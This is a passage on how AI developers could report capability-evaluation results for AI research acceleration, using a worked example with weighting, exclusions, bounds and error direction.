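The table shows what a report could disclose. It uses the earlier example, in which an AI system attempted 23 of 100 tasks and the messy tasks it attempted were unusually easy. Here, the testers left out some tasks at random to save money and others because no program could check the answers.

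| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Target task population | All 100 research tasks that the company's staff worked on from July to September, each counted equally |
| Exclusions by reason | 48 tasks had no checkable answer, and random selection left out 29 |
| Weighted result | 68% after weighting for messiness, compared with 77% before; effective sample size about 8 |
| Bounds | 39% to 87% with no assumption about the 48 tasks without a checkable answer |
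| Direction of the remaining error | The 68% is probably too high, because developers can train models more easily on tasks with checkable answers |

These five entries would help a decision-maker more than the 77% score alone. If the threshold is 60%, the original score and the weighted result are both above it, but the bounds show that the true rate could be well below it. The list of exclusions also shows where this uncertainty comes from. Attempting more of the 29 tasks left out at random would make the estimate more precise but barely narrow the bounds, so the company should pay experts to grade some of the other 48.

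The direction of the remaining error matters most when a company uses a score for only one of the two arguments. An estimate that is probably too high can still rule danger out if it is below the threshold. If it is above the threshold, the company should tell readers how large the error would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the weighted result would have to be more than eight points too high.

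A report on acceleration should include the baseline period, the models in the analysis, results under other reasonable choices, and the evidence for AI's contribution. It should also describe what the company withheld. METR did this in its assessment of Anthropic, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company that wants to keep its research tasks secret could similarly publish how many it excluded and why, without revealing what they were.
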